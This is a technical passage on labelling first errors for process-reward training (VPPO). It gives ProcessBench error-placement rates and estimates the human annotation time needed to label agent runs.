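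Placing the first error too late is worse than placing it too early, because VPPO then rewards wrong steps, whereas with an early label it still rewards only correct ones. On 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, the process reward model placed the first error correctly 63.2% of the time, too early 25.0% of the time and too late 7.3% of the time. In the other 4.5%, it found no error, and VPPO would have given no prefix credit. In a binary search, wrongly judging a prefix "good" makes the label too late, and wrongly judging one "bad" makes it too early. A reviewer labelling prefixes for this kind of training should therefore lean towards "bad" when unsure, even though this will sometimes mark a correct step as wrong.

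Liu and colleagues used ProcessBench's human labels to choose the 0.8 threshold, though people didn't label the training attempts. To build a similar set for agent runs, people would need about 2,300 hours to locate the error in 1,700 runs at 82 minutes each, before anyone checked the labels. Checking can take longer than labelling. According to *MAADBench* (2026), the first annotator of each run in the TRAIL collection spent 35 minutes on it, and four others then spent 20 minutes each verifying the result.
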